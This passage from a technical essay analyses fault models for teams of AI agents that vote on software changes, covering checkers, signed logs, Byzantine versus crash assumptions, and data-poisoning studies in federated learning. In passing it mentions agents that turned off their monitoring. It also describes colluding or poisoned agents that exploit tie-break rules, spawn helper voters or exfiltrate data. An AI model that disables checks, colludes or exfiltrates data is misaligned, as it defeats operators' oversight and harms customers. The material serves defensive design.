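Permissions limit the harm an agent can do without a vote, but they don't move it to a milder fault class, because it can still cast any vote. If Agent 6 only needs to read a copy of the change, it shouldn't have access to the live system.

A signed log may expose conflicting votes only after the peers have acted on them. The peers should therefore count only votes already in the log and ignore any agent with two conflicting entries. This works only if all peers see the same entries before they decide, which is itself an agreement problem. The designer could keep the log on separate machines that run ordinary software, which are easier to trust than the agents.

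The deadline, format check and tests should run in one place between the agent and its peers. If each peer ran its own checks, some might accept a borderline answer that others discarded. The agent also shouldn't be able to turn the checks off, as OpenAI's agents did with their monitoring. One way to prevent this is to keep the signing key in the checking software. A vote that skipped the checks would have no valid signature, just as a result that skipped its check in the matrix experiment had the wrong magic number.

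### A checker that stops nine wrong answers in ten

Suppose an agent gives a wrong answer on 5 percent of tasks. A checker stops 90 percent of its wrong answers, but it also stops 2 percent of its right ones by mistake. Out of 1,000 tasks, the results are:

| Agent's answer | Checker lets it through | Checker stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (950) | 931 | 19 |
| Wrong (50) | 5 | 45 |

The agent now gives no answer on 6.4 percent of tasks and an undetected wrong answer on 0.5 percent. Its failure rate has risen from 5 to 6.9 percent, but in about 93 percent of those failures it gives no answer, so the crash model's coverage has risen from 0 to 0.93.

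Under the earlier formula for two units that tolerate one crash, two of these agents fail with probability

2 × 0.069 × 0.931 × (0.005/0.069) + 0.069² ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent, about the same as four unchecked agents that vote. Whether this saves money depends on the checker. A set of automatic tests may cost almost nothing to run, but a second language model may cost as much as another agent.

The two designs also fail in different ways, although their totals are equal. With the checked pair, at least one wrong answer passes the check on 1.0 percent of tasks, and both agents are silent on 0.4 percent. If four unchecked agents vote "approve" or "reject" and a reliable program counts the votes, they split two to two on 1.35 percent of tasks and produce a wrong majority on only 0.05 percent. An engineer who fears a wrong approval more than a delay may therefore prefer the four agents.

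The calculation for the pair assumes that the two agents fail independently and that the checker errs independently on each answer. The most dangerous exception is a checker that misses the same kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose that on 1 percent of tasks, both agents make the same mistake and the checker always misses it, but it still stops 90 percent of their other wrong answers. Each agent then gives an undetected wrong answer on 1.4 percent of tasks instead of 0.5 percent, and only 80 percent of its failures are silent. The pair fails on 2.1 percent of tasks.

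Testing the checker might not reveal this. Engineers who plant errors to see how many it catches may never plant one in the blind spot, so they would still measure 90 percent. Choosing a checker from a different model family doesn't guarantee independence, as the shared errors of Kohli's judges showed. Automatic tests are less likely to share the agent's blind spot, unless the same model wrote them.

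False alarms can coincide too, as they did on the A330. Suppose the checker stops right answers on the same 2 percent of tasks for both agents, perhaps because it can't handle an unusual file. Both agents are silenced or wrong on those tasks, and the pair fails on 3.2 percent of all tasks. Most of the additional failures are silent, so they delay decisions rather than corrupt them. Adding agents with the same checker wouldn't prevent these failures.

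### Deviations that nobody has specified

A check can only compare an output with a condition someone has written down. Prata and colleagues suggest that a traffic-light controller may occasionally change the usual order of the lights, as long as the lights for crossing lanes are never green at the same time and don't change too quickly. A controller that kept one road on red forever would meet both conditions.

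Similarly, suppose the tests for a software change check that the program still runs and gives the right results. Agent 6 could approve a change that passes them all but copies customer data to an outside server. The tests would not stop this vote unless someone had written one that checks where the data may go.

Replication doesn't necessarily help either. Correia and colleagues list 21 failures and studies of failures in large computer systems, six of which involve problems that even Byzantine protocols can't tolerate. Most were mistakes in how people configured or operated a system. In one case, developers misunderstood what a ZooKeeper function did, so their programs correctly carried out the wrong instructions.

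Permissions come closest to covering unexpected failures, because they can forbid every action that isn't on a list. But an agent can still use a permitted action for a purpose that whoever wrote the list didn't consider. The 0.5 percent of undetected wrong answers in the checker example doesn't include such cases, because the engineer who measures the error rate will count an answer as right if the specification doesn't rule it out.

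## Should every learned agent be assumed Byzantine?

Nobody can list every way an AI agent might misuse a permitted action, so an engineer may prefer to assume that any agent that fails can do anything. Critics disagree about whether this assumption is too pessimistic or too optimistic for AI agents.

These critics object to different parts of the assumption. *Solving Consensus Using Structural Failure Models*, by Warns, Freiling and Hasselbring, divides a fault model into a functional part, which states how a single component may fail, and a structural part, which states which components may fail together. The statement "at most two of the seven agents are Byzantine" contains both. Critics who call the assumption pessimistic object to the functional part, "Byzantine", while those who call it optimistic object to the structural part, "at most two".

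### Too pessimistic about the kind of failure

Most failures observed in AI agents are stalls, omissions and unintentional mistakes. Ma, Chen and colleagues needed no category for agents that tell different peers different things, but they counted many factual errors, which no benign fault class covers. Patel and colleagues avoided the Byzantine label only by counting wrong answers as crashes. Counts of accidental failures also can't show how often someone will attack a team of agents once it controls something valuable.

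The Byzantine assumption costs money too. Without a trusted time limit, surviving two failures takes five agents if they can only crash and seven if they can fail in any way, so each decision needs 40 percent more agents. When nearly all failures are crashes, the extra agents can even make the team less reliable, as the break-even calculations showed. But a team that already has seven agents wouldn't save any by assuming crashes, and two more agents may be worth the money if one wrong approval could destroy a customer's data.

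Warning models about possible traitors can also slow agreement, as Berdoz and colleagues found. However, the delay comes from the warning, not from using a Byzantine protocol.

The remaining argument is that worst-case attackers are rare in practice. Researchers in distributed machine learning have debated this for years, using quantitative evidence.

### Evidence from distributed learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without handing over their data. Each client calculates an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. Researchers who treat some clients as Byzantine replace the average with a robust rule that discards or shrinks unusual updates.

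Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that this research assumed unrealistic attackers. Leading attacks assumed that up to 25 percent of clients were compromised, and defences assumed up to 50 percent. Google's keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of them would control about 250 million phones. The researchers tested much smaller shares on a system that simply averaged clients' updates. Some attackers could only corrupt their training data, while others could send any update.

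| Test | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients corrupt their data | 0.01% of clients send arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, since earlier work had claimed a single compromised client could stop the plain average from working at all. But on the handwriting test, accuracy still fell by ten percentage points when one client in 10,000 behaved arbitrarily, and by only two when ten times as many clients had corrupted data. So the kind of failure mattered a great deal even when attackers were rare.

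Simple protection closed most of this gap. With existing robust rules, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in most settings, even when 1 percent of clients were compromised. Limiting the size of each update, which adds very little overhead, worked as well as more elaborate rules. Some of those rules reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. With 1,000 clients whose data differed, accuracy on the photographs was only 46.9 percent under a rule called Krum, compared with 86.6 percent under the plain average.

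Papers still commonly assume a large share of attackers. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes up to 30 percent malicious clients as a realistic threat model. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows any share below half, on the grounds that a malicious majority could define what looks normal. That limit is reasonable for a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how many clients an attacker will capture.

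The argument from rarity is also weaker for a small team. One agent is 14 percent of a team of seven, so an attacker who captures just one controls a larger share than any in the table. Capturing more phones usually takes more work, but an input that captures one agent may also work on every other copy of the same model.

A narrower question is whether engineers could save anything by planning only for poisoned data, where a worker follows the algorithm correctly but trains on corrupted examples. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against Byzantine workers was overkill in this case, and concluded that it wasn't. If *f* of *n* workers have poisoned data, the error that no method of the usual kind can avoid is of the order

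(*f*/*n*) × ζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' updates differ and μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. They then proved that a robust method achieves an error of the same order when the *f* workers are fully Byzantine. By this measure, the extra protection costs at most a constant factor.

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that defending against Byzantine faults can increase the error in learning. The attacker can change only the labels on its examples, for instance by marking spam as ordinary mail, which limits how far its updates can stray from the honest average. If the honest workers' data also differ widely, a rule that removes unusual updates may remove honest ones. With a share δ of poisoned workers, the error of the plain average grows as δ², while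 that of the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, grows as δ²/(1 − 2δ)². Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's error is 1.6 times as large when a tenth of the workers are poisoned and 25 times as large when four tenths are.

In the experiments, one of ten workers was poisoned. The plain average did best when each worker held examples of only one class, but in one test where all the workers had similar data, it did clearly worse than the robust rules. The average is also safe only if the attacker can't do more than change labels, because one Byzantine worker could send an update large enough to move the average anywhere.

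The gap is clearer in how well the finished model handles new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) examines this through stability, which is how much the model can change when one honest training example changes. With an optimal robust rule, poisoned data add instability of the order *f*/(*n* − *f*). Byzantine workers add at least the order of √(*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) once they make up a third of all workers. The table gives the values of these two expressions without their unknown constants.

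| Workers | Misbehaving | Poisoned data | Byzantine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.98 | 7.07 | 7.2 |

The difference arises because Byzantine workers can watch training and react, whereas a poisoned worker's data is fixed before training starts. In the proof, the Byzantine workers push the model in one direction until they detect that a single honest example has changed, then push it the other way. This doesn't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, who measured how well the model fits the honest workers' objective when those workers draw fresh examples throughout training. They didn't measure how sensitive the model is to a fixed set of examples.

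When fewer than a third of the workers misbehave, nobody has proved that the gap in damage between Byzantine attacks and poisoned data exceeds a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 workers and found that a Byzantine attack did more damage than the worst poisoned data for every number of attackers from one to seven. For a team of seven, the unproven range is one or two faulty members, the same numbers that Byzantine agreement tolerates without signatures.

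So planning for a narrower kind of failure can bring real savings, but only if something prevents the worker from failing in worse ways. These results also concern averages, which can tolerate small errors that a yes-or-no vote can't.

### Too optimistic about the number

A Byzantine component may do anything, but the model still assumes that at most *f* components are faulty. Warns and colleagues point out that such a limit implicitly treats failures as independent. Their example is the "ping of death", a malformed network message that crashed any computer with a certain flaw. If all the servers in a system are identical, one attacker can crash them all. A Byzantine protocol with *f* = 2 would not help, even though the servers only crash, because it assumes that no more than two of them fail.

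One remedy is to replace the number with a list of the groups that may fail together. Warns and colleagues cite a proof by Fitzi and Maurer that Byzantine agreement in a synchronous system is possible exactly when no three of these groups cover the whole system. Suppose Agents 1 to 4 run one model, Agents 5, 6 and 7 each run a different one, and only one model can go wrong at a time. Any three of the four models leave out at least one agent, so the team can reach agreement even if Agents 1 to 4 are all Byzantine. In effect, each model counts as one agent, and four agents can tolerate one that is Byzantine.

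This protection no longer holds if Agents 5 and 6 fail together, a case the ordinary limit of two would have covered. The engineer also has to know which agents belong to each group, and agents that run different models may still share a tool or a poisoned file.

Dependence can be one-way. Warns and colleagues describe clients that download programs from a server, so an intruder in the server can take over the clients but not the reverse. If Agent 1 writes a summary that the other six read, capturing Agent 1 may be enough to capture them all, while capturing Agent 4 may not give the intruder any other agent. A single number can't represent this asymmetry, a jailbreak that spreads during the run, or an objective that every copy of a model shares.

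The usual protocols also assume a fixed list of members. Suppose Agent 6 is Byzantine, can start helper agents, and gives three of them a vote. The team now has ten voters and Agent 6 controls four of them, but a group of ten can tolerate only three Byzantine members. This problem is easier to solve than shared failures, because the helpers can't vote if separate software issues the signing keys and recognises only the original seven agents.

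### Correct agents that disagree

In classical replication, correct replicas give matching answers, so one that differs from the rest must be faulty. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a replica that differs can still be correct. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an authorised, correct agent may reason differently from its peers, and *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes that replicas should match approximately in meaning rather than bit for bit.

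Disagreement doesn't by itself break an agreement protocol. If software stores each agent's first verdict and sends only that, randomness in the agent can't change the verdict during the protocol. Problems arise when models have to carry out the protocol themselves. Anand and Pappas found that such agents can fail to agree even when fewer than a third are faulty. Even when ordinary software runs the protocol, disagreement among honest agents leaves less margin against agents that lie.

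Suppose seven agents vote on each task, and some of them are liars that always vote for the wrong answer. Each honest agent reports its own verdict, which is wrong on 5 percent of tasks, independently of the others. The table compares a simple majority with a rule that requires five matching votes.

| Liars among seven | Majority is wrong | Five-vote rule is wrong | Five-vote rule gives no decision |
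|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.009% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Two liars are within the Byzantine limit, so the protocol would still ensure that all honest agents reach the same decision. But under majority voting, that decision would be wrong more than 100 times as often as without liars, and under the five-vote rule, the team would reach no decision on more than a fifth of tasks.

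A few Byzantine agents can also exploit the rules of a vote. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found such a case in their own protocol, with ten agents, two of them Byzantine. The eight honest agents voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Both Byzantine agents voted with the three that supported the claim, and the published tie-break rule resolved the tie in favour of support. The protocol then issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict.

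Refusing to certify ties was enough to fix this case. But the winning verdict is guaranteed to be the one most honest agents chose only if it leads by more than *f* votes. With seven agents and *f* = 2, it must win by at least five votes to two. If both liars are among the five, three honest votes still outnumber two.

Attacks are also harder to filter out when honest agents' answers vary widely. Xu and colleagues converted each agent's answer and reasons into a point on a sphere, where similar texts lie close together, and accepted only answers within 0.65 radians of a central one. A tenth of the honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre. They then wrote attacks that kept the popular verdict and cited real evidence but corrupted the reasoning. About 90 percent of the harder-to-detect attacks fell within the accepted distance. A filter strict enough to stop them would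 also have rejected many honest agents.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have one group of agents answer a question and another group score the answers. Their system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which a few extreme values can't move far. It chose a correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo and Park estimated that systems that vote on a leader's proposal would score 64 and 50, but they assumed that the leader proposed the weakest answer that could still win.

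The honest scorers often disagreed. In one example, eight of them scored the same wrong answer between 17 and 94 out of 100. When Jo and Park added colluding scorers to these eight, the system kept choosing a correct answer with up to six colluders. With seven, it chose the attacker's answer, although eight of the 15 scorers were honest. The attackers' answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, so subtler ones might have been chosen with fewer colluders.

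Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, depart furthest from classical agreement. They require each answer the system gives to be at least as good as the one before, but they don't require every agent to decide the same value. Their proof assumes that an agent that reads its peers' answers will produce an answer at least as good as the best of theirs.

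Their own test suggests that this isn't always true. The small model Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 3 percent of competition mathematics problems to solving 54 percent after reading the work of DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 70 percent. The protocol covers only agents that stop responding, so it doesn't cover a malicious peer that tries to make its readers worse.

Even that class is hard to recognise. When three models worked on the same kind of problem, the slowest in each round took 371 seconds on average and the fastest took 6. A one-minute deadline would often have counted a correct agent as failed.

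The table lists what these systems and that of Lee and colleagues assume.

| System | Kind of failure | Number of failures | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Park | Byzantine | less than half of each group | a known time limit; honest answers follow a known distribution |
| Xu and colleagues | Byzantine | less than a third | identical conversion of text into numbers on every machine |
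| Lee and colleagues | Byzantine | a known limit among each agent's neighbours | a fixed network; one correct answer to each question |
| Ruan and colleagues | fail-stop | less than half | reading peers' answers never makes an agent worse than the best of them |

Each system replaces the assumption that honest models give matching answers with another assumption about their behaviour. Those assumptions also need testing, because a new model may behave differently.

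### When both objections hold

A team can assume too severe a kind of failure while underestimating how many agents will fail at once. Suppose seven copies of a model each stall independently on 5 percent of tasks and normally never send a wrong vote. On one task in 1,000, however, a poisoned file compromises all seven. With no time limit it can trust, the team can use a protocol that tolerates three crashes or one that tolerates two Byzantine failures.

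The crash protocol fails on 0.12 percent of tasks, 0.02 percent because too many agents stall and 0.10 percent because of the poisoned file. The Byzantine protocol fails on 0.48 percent, because three stalled agents are enough to stop it and it can't tolerate seven captured agents either. It therefore causes more frequent delays without protecting the team from the captured agents' false outputs.

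If the poisoned file reached only Agent 6, the Byzantine protocol would keep that agent from making the others disagree. The protocol would still stall more often, but an engineer might accept four delays in 1,000 tasks to prevent one corrupted decision. In this example, the value of assuming Byzantine failures depends almost entirely on how many agents read the file.

### A class for each interface

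An engineer also doesn't have to choose one fault class for the whole agent. Agent 4's peers and operators deal with it through several interfaces, and software may restrict some much more tightly than others. Chu makes a related argument about security in her survey, which divides agent systems into seven layers, including the model, its memory, its tools and its coordination with peers. She argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. For instance, checking the signature on a vote doesn't detect a poisoned memory.

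In distributed learning, for example, Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker show that it calculated its update correctly from data it had committed to, without revealing the data. The worker can then no longer send arbitrary updates, but it can still choose poisoned data, so the data remains as untrusted as before.

For the seven agents, an assignment might look like this:

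| Interface of Agent 4 | What restricts it | What to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of its vote | separate software sends one signed copy to everyone | omission |
| Content of its vote | only "approve" or "reject" is valid | the same wrong vote to everyone |
| Estimate of downtime | software rejects values outside a set range | a wrong value within the range |
| Written reasons | little or nothing | Byzantine |
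| Access to the live system | permissions | any permitted action |

If the separate software also runs the voting protocol and no agent can alter it, it does the job of the tamper-proof modules described earlier, so the team can agree despite three faulty agents. But in the earlier example, a simple majority would still be wrong on 18.5 percent of tasks if three agents lied.

Narrowing an agent's interface can make the fault class assigned to it easier to defend. When Xu and colleagues made agents answer in a stricter format, the variation between honest answers fell to about a twentieth, while the attacks stayed as far from the honest answers as before, so attacks that had been hidden among them stood out. But a strict format may leave no room for an agent to report an unusual observation that should have stopped a change.

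Interfaces can also affect each other. If Agent 4 reads Agent 6's reasons before committing to a vote, text from a Byzantine interface can change a vote that the engineer had assumed to be honest. Each row of the table is a separate assumption that may be wrong. If the five assumptions are independent and each has a 99 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 95 percent. Assuming that every agent is Byzantine avoids this risk for everything that passes between the agents.

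The number of failures a system can tolerate also differs by interface. If any agent can delete the live database by itself, the system cannot tolerate even one bad agent.
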